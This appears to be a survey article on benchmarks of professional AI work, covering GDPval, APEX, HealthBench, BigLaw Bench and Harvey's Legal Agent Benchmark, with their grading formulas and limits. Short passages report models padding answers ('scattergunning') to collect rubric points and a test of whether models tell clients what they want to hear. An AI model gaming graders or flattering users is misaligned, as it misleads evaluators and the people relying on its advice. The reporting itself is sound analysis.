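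The size of the fall is hard to interpret. OpenAI ran the experiment on an earlier version of the open subset, so the scores don't match the main results, and GPT-5 was the only model it tested on the short requests. A professional who had never met the client might also do worse on those requests, but the deliverables used for comparison came from professionals who already knew the situation. Still, the result shows that part of a model's GDPval score depends on the work the expert did beforehand to decide what the job was and write it all down.

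The graders rated 89% of the requests as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work, and 8% as too vague. Yet Patwardhan and colleagues concede that in real life it often takes effort to find out what a task involves. Both can be true if the graders had in mind a request that was ready to hand over, after the meetings and emails that led to it. The team calls the present set of tasks a limited first cut and plans to make later versions more interactive, so that a model has to find some of the context itself.

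The score applies best to work that arrives with full instructions. A firm whose staff would have to write those instructions for every job should expect a worse result or count the time spent writing them.

### Newer scores and the automated version

The 2025 win rates are now out of date. The conference poster reports a top score of roughly 74%, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. These scores measure how often a model succeeds against a professional, so they cannot exceed 100%. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this limit and suggested replacing the human deliverables with those of increasingly strong models.

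OpenAI has since stopped featuring its own version of GDPval in its launches. Its July 2026 announcement of a model family, *GPT‑5.6*, lists results from GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis, but no win rate against professionals. The benchmark tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's next major launch, include neither. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* called the omission odd because OpenAI was presenting the model as the start of an era in which AI outperforms people at valuable work.

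GDPval-AA uses the same 220 open tasks but a different kind of contest:

| | GDPval | GDPval-AA v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | A professional's deliverable | Another model's deliverable |
| Grader | Experts in the occupation | Language models |
| A tie counts as | A success, in the headline figure | Half a win |
| Result | Percentage | Elo rating |

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model works as an agent with web search, a code environment and up to 250 turns. One of three automated graders (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) then compares two models' submissions, labelled only A and B. The grader receives the request, the reference files and both submissions, as text and as page images. Early matches pair each model with a wide range of others. Later matches mostly pair models with similar ratings, because those results help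 most in ranking the models.

Elo is a rating system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. On the usual scale, the expected score of the higher-rated player is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the gap. On the leaderboard of late November 2026, Artificial Analysis has Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Claude Fable 5.2 has 1830. The gap of 36 points between the two Claude models means that Opus 5.5 should win about 55% of their matches, a narrow lead that is within the margins of error. The prediction is approximate, because the current method also adjusts for how reliable each automated grader has been.

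None of these ratings shows how a model compares with a person. The current scale is fixed by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600, so a rating of 1866 only places a model relative to other models. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the first version, in which Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge and GPT-5.2 led with 1428. In June 2026, a second version introduced the three judges and set professionals' deliverables at about 1000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

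That human reference point allowed a rough check against OpenAI's own scores. GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1494 on the second version, which implies an expected score of about 94% against a professional. It scored 84.9% on OpenAI's GDPval, even though OpenAI's headline method counts ties more generously. The AI judges may favour work by AI, and Artificial Analysis also ran the model with different tools. The formula that converts ratings into expected scores may also be inaccurate for such a large difference in ratings. The two scores are therefore not interchangeable. Artificial Analysis still publishes GDPval-AA but removed it from version 5.0 of its main index of model ability.

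### From a win rate to time saved

When GDPval came out, Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) repeated a claim from the research that the best models complete the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. The comparison covers only the time to produce a file, not the time someone then needs to read it, decide whether to use it, and redo the work if it isn't good enough.

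An appendix by Patwardhan and colleagues takes this into account. In their basic scenario, a professional gives the task to a model once, reviews the result, and does the whole job personally if the result falls short. The speed-up is

H / (M + R + (1 − w)H)

where:

- H is the time a professional needs without AI, 404 minutes on average
- M is the time the model takes, about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5
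- R is the time a professional needs to review the model's work, 109 minutes
- w is the model's win rate, 0.39 for GPT-5

The professional always spends M and R, and also spends H in the 61% of cases where the model's work isn't good enough. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This saves 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours, a speed-up of 404/360, or 1.12. Without counting the review and the repairs, the speed-up would be 90.

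| Model | Win rate | Ignoring review | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four, yet using it would have slowed the professional down. A model saves time only if the work it saves, wH, is greater than the time needed to run and review it, M + R. The break-even win rate is therefore 113.5 / 404, or about 28%. Even a model that always won would make the professional only about 3.6 times faster, because 109 minutes of review would remain. With GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% and the same times as for GPT-5, the speed-up would be about 2.3. Beyond that point, quicker reviewing would help more than a faster model.

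Checking the work also reduces the cost savings. GPT-5's work costs 474 times less than the professional's if nobody checks it. If someone reviews it once and redoes the job where necessary, the whole process is 1.18 times cheaper.

These results depend heavily on which average task time is used. The 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) is well below the 9.5-hour average for the open subset in the paper's own task statistics. With 9.5 hours, GPT-5's speed-up would be 1.24 and the break-even win rate about 20%.

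Using a single average win rate also overstates the speed-up, because models do worst on the longest tasks, where redoing the work takes the most time. For example, suppose a model succeeds half the time on a two-hour task and 28% of the time on a task of about eleven and a half hours. The pair has the same average length and win rate as in the paper's calculation, but if each review still takes 109 minutes, the speed-up is only 1.03. The calculation for repeated tries also gives each new attempt the same chance of success, though a model that lacks the skill for a task may fail it every time.

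Other assumptions make the model look less useful than it would be. The formula assumes that the professional redoes the task whenever the model's deliverable loses, though experts called only about 29% of GPT-5's losing deliverables bad or catastrophic. If the professional redid only those, the speed-up would be about 2.2. Patwardhan and colleagues add that people would improve their instructions after a failed attempt and get quicker at reviewing. The review time is also uncertain because it comes from graders who were comparing deliverables, whereas a real reviewer would have only the model's version, with no professional's answer to show what was missing.

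The formula omits the cost of writing the request and gathering the files, as well as the cost of the checks that a professional's own work normally gets. It also assumes that the reviewer catches every unacceptable deliverable. The largest omission, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, is the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

A rough calculation shows how much such mistakes could matter. About 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables were catastrophic, which is close to 2% of everything it produced. If reviewers miss one in ten of these, a catastrophic mistake would get through about once in 550 tasks. By the paper's figures, using GPT-5 saves about $54 per task, or roughly $30,000 over 550 tasks. A single wrong diagnosis or botched contract could easily cost more. The professional working alone would make some expensive mistakes too, which the formula also leaves out.

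## Grading with a checklist: APEX and HealthBench

GDPval's human graders spend more than an hour on each comparison and have to start again with every new model. With a rubric, experts do most of their work at the beginning, and an automated grader can then check any number of answers. Mercor's APEX and OpenAI's HealthBench both grade this way. APEX gives every criterion the same weight, while HealthBench assigns points to each one and subtracts points for errors.

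### How experts write a rubric

Mercor recruited 76 experts for the first version of APEX, released in September 2025. Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues explain in *The AI Productivity Index* (2025) that applicants had a 30- to 45-minute interview, and those who did well took a paid test in writing requests and rubrics. The experts started 300 tasks across the benchmark's four jobs, and reviewers accepted 200. Each would take a professional one to eight hours.

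Each expert wrote a request based on their own work and found or created the source documents. A reviewer could approve the request, ask for changes or drop it. The expert wrote the rubric only after the request was approved, and the rubric then went through its own review. The average rubric had 29 criteria.

Each criterion has to be specific enough for a grader to mark it true or false. It also has to make sense on its own, because APEX's grading models receive only the answer and one criterion at a time, without the request or the source documents. The expert must therefore put the correct result into the criterion. In one published banking task, the model being tested calculates what investors would earn from selling a distributor of heating and cooling supplies. One criterion requires an annual return of 29.79% and accepts anything from 29.49% to 30.09%.

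Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) voted on whether the answer met each criterion, and the score for a task was the percentage of criteria met. Each model under test attempted every task three times, and Mercor kept the median score. The tested models received the source documents with the request. Bencheck and colleagues expect scores would be lower if the models had to find the documents themselves.

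### A legal memo with 22 criteria

Bencheck and colleagues published one legal task, which is not in the scored set, with its full rubric as an example. The task is set at a law firm in June 2025. A client's late wife, a musician, signed a contract with Warner Music Group on December 31, 1988 and then released three albums. The contract describes her as an independent contractor but the recordings as "works made for hire", which would make Warner their legal author. The client wants to know whether he owns the recordings and, if not, whether he can get them back. The answer must be a memo of at most 1,500 words that uses only the supplied sources.

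According to the rubric, the recordings are not works made for hire, whatever the contract says. A contractor's work qualifies only if it belongs to one of nine legal categories, and sound recordings are in none of them. The musician was therefore the first owner, and she transferred her rights to Warner. Her widower owns nothing today, but he can end the transfer during a five-year period that begins 35 years after the contract, if he gives at least two years' notice.

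| What the criteria cover | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Form | 3 | The memo stays within 1,500 words |
| Who owned the recordings, and who owns them now | 8 | The albums are not works made for hire |
| The right to reclaim them | 6 | The five-year period closes on December 31, 2028 |
| How to give notice | 4 | The Copyright Office must record a copy |
| What the client should do | 1 | He should serve notice as soon as possible |

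Each criterion is worth one twenty-second of the score, so keeping to the word limit earns as much as reaching the central legal conclusion. Some mistakes still lose more points than others, because later conclusions depend on earlier ones. A memo based on the contract's label would advise the widower that he could never recover the recordings, since the right to reclaim does not cover works made for hire. Following that advice would lose him everything he asked about. The memo would also fail most of the later criteria, but it could still score 8 out of 22, or 36%, by meeting all three criteria on form, three on general statements of law, the one on the musician's status as a contractor, and the one on who owns the recordings today.

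The criterion on what the client should do also appears to contain a mistake. It calls for notice before the end of 2028, to take effect two years later. But under the rubric's other criteria, the transfer has to end by December 31, 2028, so the client would have to give notice by the end of 2026. A memo with the wrong deadline would pass this criterion, and a grader who read it literally might fail a memo with the right one.

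The request requires the model to assume that the musician was a contractor under the Supreme Court's test and that the albums don't count as compilations, which are one of the nine categories. A lawyer with a real client would have to argue both points. Without these assumptions, good lawyers could reach different conclusions, and a rubric with one correct outcome would be unfair to some of them.

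### APEX scores since 2025

GPT-5 came first among the 23 models in the original test, with 64.2%. Mercor then doubled the benchmark to 400 tasks, 100 for each job, and GPT-5 led again with 67.0%, as Foody, Nitski and Vidgen reported in *Expanding the AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025). The higher score doesn't show progress, because Mercor also changed the rubrics and the scoring. The average rubric shrank from 29 criteria to 15, partly because Mercor removed criteria it considered excessive from the older tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro became the only grader, and the mean of eight attempts replaced the median of three.

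Mercor now calls the benchmark APEX-1. Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads the current table in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 81.1%, plus or minus 2.0 points. Gemini 4 Carbon has 80.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 76.9%. The gains since 2025 differ greatly by job, as a comparison with the separate leaderboards in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index* shows:

| Job | Best score, November 2025 | Best score now |
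|---|---|---|
| Management consultant | 64.0% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 87.0% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Investment banking associate | 63.0% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 83.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Primary care doctor | 65.5% (GPT-5) | 76.8% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| Corporate lawyer | 77.9% (GPT-5) | 79.7% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

The best legal score has risen by less than two points in a year, while the best consulting score has risen by 23. Some of the legal criteria that models still fail may be wrong, like the deadline in the copyright memo, or may require material that a good lawyer would leave out. In that case the highest achievable score is below 100%. A change of grader could produce a similar pattern, and Mercor doesn't name the current grader.

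### HealthBench's points and penalties

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a user message that the model answers. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and the conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

The conversations are simulated, and the user in them may be a member of the public or a clinician. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that they were produced through synthetic generation, in which a language model writes the text, and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad answers.

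The doctors wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. A desirable feature earns up to 10 points, as TechRound explains, and an error carries a penalty. An automated grader, GPT-4.1, checks the reply against one criterion at a time and, unlike the APEX graders, also sees the conversation. The score for a reply is

score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones / total positive points available

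Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source copy of the test, illustrates this with a 45-year-old woman with diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she fears needles and low blood sugar. The rubric gives 7 points for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles, 5 for explaining why she needs insulin and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It subtracts 8 points for invented clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation. A reply with all four merits and neither fault scores 100%. If it also contained invented clinical information, it would score 64%.

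Penalties can make a conversation's score negative. OpenAI averages these scores and, if the average is negative, raises it to zero. The average behind GPT-4o's published score of 0.0% on the hardest conversations could therefore be well below zero.

HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations on which models did badly. Another subset, HealthBench Consensus, has 3,671 conversations and only 34 different criteria, which describe important behaviour that several doctors agreed on. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59.8% on the full set, 31.6% on Hard and 92.8% on Consensus, so readers need to know which version a HealthBench score comes from.

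### One answer scored both ways

Suppose someone with chest pain asks a model what to do. The rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 7 for listing the signs of a heart attack and 5 for telling them not to drive. It subtracts 8 for recommending a dangerous dose of a drug. The model tells the person to call an ambulance and not to drive, but also recommends the dangerous dose.

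The reply scores (10 + 5 − 8) / 22 = 7/22, or 32%, under HealthBench's formula. To count the items equally, the grader has to turn the penalty into a fourth criterion, "avoids a dangerous dose". The reply meets two of the four and scores 50%. The original APEX rubrics had no negative criteria. If the expert hadn't included an item about the dose, the reply would meet two of three criteria and score 67%, with no penalty for the error.

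| Reply | Weighted, with penalty | Four items counted equally | Three merits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance, no driving, dangerous dose | 32% | 50% | 67% |
| Ambulance, no driving | 68% | 75% | 67% |
| Heart attack signs, no driving | 55% | 75% | 67% |
| Blank | 0% | 25% | 0% |

If every checklist item counts equally, a reply gets the same credit for calling an ambulance as for listing symptoms. A blank reply also scores 25%, because it avoids the error. Weighting the items fixes both problems, but someone has to choose the weights. A dangerous dose might kill the patient, which could justify a penalty of 15 instead of 8, and the first reply would then score zero.

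*GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench because its doctors did not explicitly explain why they ranked one point above another or formally link the criteria to medical evidence. GAPS instead generates its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. This makes each criterion easier to trace to a source, but a guideline is unlikely to cover everything a good reply needs, such as how to calm someone who is afraid of needles. Equal weights are easier to defend as not arbitrary, but they also imply a judgement that every item matters equally.

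### Advice for the public and work for clinicians

Much of HealthBench tests advice to lay people, which is a different skill from producing the documents a clinician needs. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a comparable Chinese benchmark, reports its own split between professional and lay users but found no such figures for HealthBench. The themes of HealthBench's conversations give some idea, since only 477 of the 5,000 (9.5%) involve clinical documentation or other structured work with health data. The largest themes are adapting advice to different countries and resources (21.9%), responding under uncertainty (21.4%) and matching the user's level of knowledge (18.4%). Clinicians ask some of those questions too, but the model's output is still a chat reply. So although a high score is good evidence that a model can answer health questions, it is weak evidence that the model can write a discharge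 summary.

The same difference affects the comparison with physicians. OpenAI asked physicians to write their own replies, some without help and some with access to replies from its models:

| Who wrote the reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 0.13 |
| Physicians with September 2024 models | 0.31 |
| Physicians with April 2025 models | 0.48 |
| April 2025 models alone | 0.49 |

Physicians improved on the older models' replies but not on the newer ones. Unaided physicians scored 0.13, which looks far too low to be a measure of medical skill. OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally answer patients in this format. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, so a doctor who typed only the two or three most important things would lose much of the credit. The baseline shows that models write fuller chat replies than doctors do, but not that they are better at medicine.

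HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is closer to a clinician's job. It has 525 tasks in which a clinician consults a model about a patient's care, asks for help with writing and documentation, or does medical research. About a third are adversarial. OpenAI again compared its model with physicians, this time giving the physicians unlimited time and web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* says OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 still did better. Haste is not a good explanation for these physicians' lower scores, but they may have written replies that served a colleague well and matched fewer of the rubric's items.

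In Mercor's current runs of HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra scores 64.5%, GPT-6.1 Sol 64.4% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 62.7%. The gap between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's is hard to interpret. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* notes that OpenAI picked tasks its own models found hard, which puts them at a disadvantage. But the grader, GPT-5.4, is also an OpenAI model and may favour answers that resemble its own.

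### Longer answers collect more points

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, and a plain checklist doesn't charge for the extra reading. The scores on HealthBench Professional therefore include an adjustment for length:

adjusted score = score − 2.94 × (length − 2,000) / 1,000

A reply of 2,000 characters keeps its score, one of 4,000 loses 5.9 percentage points, and replies shorter than 2,000 gain points.

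The length adjustment can change which model scores higher. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies a larger penalty, 7.84 points per 1,000 characters, to HealthBench Hard. With extended reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol gets an adjusted 41.2% and the medical model KMed-31B gets 25.3%. KMed-31B's replies average about 4,100 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. Reversing the adjustment gives roughly 42% for KMed-31B and 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so KMed-31B, the smaller model, would have scored higher without it.

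The formula is crude because it deducts as much for a page of repetition as for a page of details that the clinician requested, and a thorough clinical letter may need well over 2,000 characters. It would also give a blank reply nearly 16% on Hard, as long as the reply triggered no penalties. OpenAI's approach does at least penalize length, and by an amount that readers can see.

Bencheck and colleagues had the same concern about APEX and called the problem "scattergunning". Qwen 3 235B and DeepSeek R1 wrote repetitive and partly irrelevant answers to several tasks but still scored well because the answers contained the necessary facts. The team concluded that the problem was not substantial, since answer length explained only 2% of the variation in scores overall. But that test combined easy and hard tasks, so differences in difficulty could hide an effect of length. Comparing long and short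 answers to the same task would be a better check.

Mercor has since made its grading stricter. In a post about APEX-Agents, its benchmark of longer assignments, Mercor (2026) describes a new grading model that gives no credit for an item when the answer hedges between several possibilities. A banker, for example, normally has to choose between the mean and the median for a valuation. Experts also audited the tasks to make sure each had a clear answer, because hedging is reasonable when the request leaves something open. The rule against hedging would be harder to apply in medicine, where a doctor is often right to list several possible diagnoses.

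Developers can also train a model to cover the checklist. *Cura 1T*, a July 2026 report on a healthcare model, found that the starting model lost most of its HealthBench points through omissions and few through penalties. Training on the missing points raised its score on HealthBench Professional from 0.503 to 0.601, but on the cases that got worse, the score fell by 0.252. The developers discarded that version, which they would have kept if they had looked only at the average. They then removed template boilerplate from the training material, shortened the training and reached 0.634.

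### Merits that the checklist leaves out

An answer gets no credit for a strength the rubric's author didn't think of. The copyright memo's rubric has no criterion for warning the widower that Warner might contest his claim, or for suggesting that he use the approaching deadline to negotiate better terms. A senior lawyer might value either one more than correct citation style, which does have a criterion. GDPval's graders compare whole documents, so they can reward either point.

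The designers rely mainly on review to catch such omissions. Each APEX task went through several rounds of review, and Bencheck and colleagues suggest labelling criteria in future by importance and by how they depend on one another. Adding criteria would give credit for more of an answer's strengths, but it would also reward longer answers. Mercor cut the lists roughly in half, so each remaining criterion carries more weight and more of a good answer goes unrewarded.

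Errors outside the checklist are a more serious gap. Bencheck and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can meet many APEX criteria and still contain invented facts, though they found no systematic pattern of false claims when they read through high-scoring answers. HealthBench penalises only errors that a doctor anticipated or described in general terms, such as "invents clinical information", and a grading model must still detect the invention.

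### When experts disagree about the standard

A rubric makes one expert's view of a good answer the standard, and other experts may not share it. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged the same reply against the same criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. All the judgements concerned the 34 consensus criteria, which OpenAI had chosen for broad agreement, so disagreement about the other criteria may be greater.

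Physicians disagreed most often about whether a reply had properly sought missing information (30%), and often about emergency referrals too (26%). Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks, so replacing the harshest graders would change little. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and most of the rest depended on the particular case.

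Two physicians mostly agreed when a reply was clearly good or clearly bad, and disagreed about borderline ones. Part of this pattern arises because Borgohain and Mariathas measured each reply's quality from the same physicians' marks, but a weaker pattern remained after they corrected for this.

When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Benchmark makers could therefore reduce disagreement by writing fuller cases, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

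OpenAI's designers consider some disagreement "inherent in the exercise" and list differences in specialty, risk tolerance and communication style among the causes. Their main response is the Consensus subset, which covers less in exchange for greater agreement. o3 already scored above 90% on it in 2025, which leaves little room to distinguish newer models.

Mercor had similar trouble with medicine, which produced more disagreement between authors and reviewers than any other APEX job. Bencheck and colleagues caution that the value of a medical answer depends on local standards of care. A model that follows British practice could lose points on a rubric written by an American doctor without giving the patient bad advice.

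### Partial credit for work nobody could use

Both benchmarks let strengths in one part of an answer make up for failures in another, but a client often needs the whole job done. A valuation with a sound method and clear formatting but one wrong input may meet most of its criteria and still give the wrong price. *ClinConsensus* calls HealthBench's method compensatory, and its own scoring gives no credit to answers below a threshold.

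Bencheck and colleagues accept this objection. They write that an answer scoring 60% "might be effectively useless", and report that their legal advisers expect a model's value to jump at thresholds instead of rising steadily. They add that a mediocre model can still be useful in a product that makes the limits of its knowledge clear to users.

An average score also doesn't show how often a model fully completes a task. Gemini 4 Argon's 81.1% on APEX-1 could come from perfect answers to about four fifths of the tasks and complete failure on the rest, or from answers that all lack about a fifth of what the expert wanted. A firm could delegate work to the first kind of model if it could spot the failures, but someone would have to complete every answer from the second.

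HealthBench also includes a test of worst-case reliability, which scores the worst of several replies to the same conversation. This is useful in medicine, where one dangerous reply can outweigh many good ones, but each reply can still earn partial credit. Other medical benchmarks are stricter. PhysicianBench counts a case as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint (*InclusionMed*, 2026). Mercor reports the share of fully correct tasks for some of its other benchmarks, but it ranks models on APEX-1 by the average percentage of criteria they meet.

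## Grading legal work: BigLaw Bench and the Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, has built two benchmarks of legal work. BigLaw Bench, from August 2024, gives partial credit, with points for each thing an answer gets right. The Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), from May 2026, uses all-pass grading, which counts a task as done only if the work meets every criterion. Leading models score about 90% on BigLaw Bench. The best model on LAB passes about 27% of tasks, although it meets 96% of the individual criteria.

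### From time entries to test tasks

Lawyers at large firms bill by the hour and log their work in short time entries. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) explains that the company's legal researchers, many of them from such firms, turned entries like these into tasks. Each task is a prompt, usually with documents attached. Time entries are a sensible starting point because they record what clients pay for, though they omit unbilled work such as training junior colleagues.

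The core test has 100 tasks, according to Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*. The percentages that Harvey published work out to 53 transactional tasks, which concern deals, and 47 litigation tasks, which concern disputes:

| Transactional work | Tasks | Litigation work | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate strategy and advice | 15 | Analysis of court filings | 12 |
| Drafting | 13 | Case management | 11 |
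| Legal research | 7 | Drafting | 7 |
| Due diligence | 6 | Case law research | 4 |
| Risk and compliance | 5 | Transcript analysis | 4 |
| Negotiation strategy | 3 | Document review | 3 |
| Deal management | 2 | Regulatory advice | 3 |
| Transaction structuring | 2 | Trial preparation | 3 |

In one published litigation task, the model must write a detailed chronology of events from five trial exhibits and then identify any conflicts, gaps, contradictions or ambiguities in them. The rubric has 12 criteria, which is typical of the 30 tasks that Yang and colleagues released with Harvey's permission. Rubrics in that set range from two criteria, for a question about which form to file, to 26, for an email advising a client what it may not do between signing and closing a deal.

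An answer earns points for each requirement it meets, with more points for more important requirements. Harvey subtracts points for invented facts, irrelevant material, and the wrong tone or length. The answer score uses the same formula as HealthBench. If the rubric for the trial exhibits offered 20 points, a chronology that earned 16 but lost 3 for describing a meeting that never took place would score 65%.

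Harvey interprets the answer score as the share of a lawyer-quality product that the model has completed. This is too generous, because points measure the content of an answer rather than the labour it saves. A lawyer who received the chronology that scored 65% would have to check every entry against the exhibits to find the invented meeting, which could take nearly as long as writing the chronology from scratch.

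### A separate score for citations

Harvey also calculates a source score, the share of an answer's correct statements that the model backs with an accurate source. If an answer has to say that a termination fee is $10 million, the model gets the source point only by linking that statement to a document that proves it. The two scores are independent, so an entirely correct answer could have a source score of zero.

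A citation only has to name the right document, according to Harvey's follow-up post on sources, *BigLaw Bench* (2024), although Harvey expects its own products to link to the exact passage. Unnecessary citations neither earn nor lose points.

Harvey chose the low standard because general-purpose models of the time did poorly when they had to cite sources and reason at once. When Harvey instructed the models to give sources, they made up quotations and page numbers, and their answers got worse. In one comparison, ChatGPT gave a much shorter answer when asked for references and got the termination fee wrong. Harvey therefore scored the models without asking them for sources. Apart from Harvey's own system, only ChatGPT gave sources unprompted in a meaningful number of tasks.

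The launch comparison was therefore between a product designed to cite sources and chatbots that had not been asked to cite them. It fairly represented what a lawyer would have received by default in 2024, but it is out of date as a measure of what models can do.

### Scores since 2024 and the newer extensions

At launch, Harvey's own system had an answer score of 74% and GPT-4o had 61%. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general-purpose models have since reached about 90% with the generation of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, up from about 60% for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5.

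Some kinds of mistakes have become rare. For example, one task asks the model to list which statements US evidence law treats as not hearsay and which it treats as hearsay but still admissible. Early models often mixed up the two groups or swapped them entirely. Most models now list both groups correctly, especially with web search.

Harvey has also used the tasks to test whether models tell clients what they want to hear. In one task, the model predicts whether certain actions would trigger a clause entitling an investor to terms as good as anyone else's. Harvey asked the question neutrally, then as a fund manager looking for a loophole, and then as the investor hoping to benefit. The model should make the same prediction each time, because the law doesn't change.

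With scores on the core test already close to the maximum, Harvey announced extensions for other countries, individual practice areas and legal research. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2026) describes the extension for other countries, which covers Britain, Australia and Spain. More than two dozen experts worked on it, with Mercor as data partner. In a Spanish task, the personnel directors of six technology companies agree to cap salaries and not to poach each other's staff, and one of them boasts about it in an interview. The model must write a memo on how the law classifies the agreement and what fines might follow. Harvey had found in other research that models can perform worse as the legal setting becomes more local.

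*Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) describes the research extension as a set of US case law problems that leading models could not solve even with web search. The model must find the relevant cases itself and cite them, so the result measures search and answering together. Harvey, like the makers of GDPx, chose problems for their difficulty, so the set is not a representative sample of legal research.

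### What lawyers prefer when they see two answers

Harvey also runs Arena, a test without rubrics. Lawyers compare two answers to the same task, choose one or declare a tie, and explain why (De la Roche, 2025, *Introducing BigLaw Bench*). Three to ten lawyers review each pair, and across all pairs lawyers cast tens of thousands of votes a month. Harvey converts the votes into Elo ratings and groups the reasons under alignment, trust, presentation and intelligence.

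In the results published in November 2025, lawyers preferred Harvey's newest assistant, built mainly on GPT-5, to Claude 4.5 in 70% of comparisons. Harvey has an interest in that result. De la Roche also points out that Elo ratings don't reflect the margin of victory, so a system that is always slightly better gets the same rating as one that is always far better.

Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of grading directly, using 30 BigLaw Bench tasks and 51 lawyers. Harvey supplied the tasks, and one of its employees is a co-author. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers under instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. The lawyers scored some answers with Harvey's rubrics and compared others in pairs. Yang and colleagues then checked how well each method recovered the intended order:

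| | Rubric | Comparison in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order, by task | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Single judgements that put the better answer first | 54% | 67% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

A correlation of 1 means a perfect match with the intended order, and 0 means no relationship. The rubric scores barely matched the intended order. On about three quarters of the criteria, a better and a worse answer received the same points. When GPT-5.4 did the grading, penalties put excellent answers slightly behind intermediate ones. The excellent answers earned more positive points (10.3 against 9.4) but also lost more (3.0 against 1.9).

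Length complicates the result because the better answer was also the longer one in 99% of the pairs. In a follow-up, Claude rewrote the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. The share of pairs in which they preferred the excellent answer fell from 70% to 44%. Some of the added text may have been useful, but the lawyers' preferences clearly depended heavily on length or something that came with it. The intended order is also an imperfect standard because it depends on whether Claude followed an instruction to write less well. If all three answers contained the same key facts, a rubric that checks for those facts should score them equally.

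### Why Harvey built the Legal Agent Benchmark

In BigLaw Bench, the model receives the relevant documents and gives one answer, whereas an associate at a law firm usually has to work out which files matter. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, say that no existing benchmark tracked agents on long legal tasks. They wanted a benchmark that would show progress in law as early as coding benchmarks had shown it in software.

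The first version had more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas and over 75,000 criteria. Harvey published the tasks, rubrics and software, and keeps a held-out set for scoring. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* now lists 1,749 public tasks, including contract work for in-house legal teams. A newer part of the benchmark simulates a whole law firm with 46 fictional clients and 9,288 files, according to *Recursa* (2026).

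In Harvey's example task, a fictional buyer wants to acquire Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. Some of Crestview's contracts contain change-of-control provisions, which give the other party certain rights if the company is sold. A partner tells the agent to find these provisions, assess the risk to the deal, recommend next steps and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The task folder holds eight important contracts mixed with files that may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred pay plan.

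The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the documents. Each issue has four to nine criteria, on the facts, the severity of the risk, the money at stake and the recommended action. One simple criterion requires the memo to note that a licence from a company called Pinnacle stops being exclusive after a sale. Harder ones require the agent to add up the financial exposure, set out a timeline for obtaining consents, and reconcile contracts that define a change of control differently. The rubric is typical in size, as *Parthenon Law* (2026) gives a median of 57 criteria per task.

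### The arithmetic of all-pass grading

If an agent meets each criterion with probability p, and the criteria are independent of one another, the chance that it meets all n of them is pⁿ. For the Crestview memo, n is 57:

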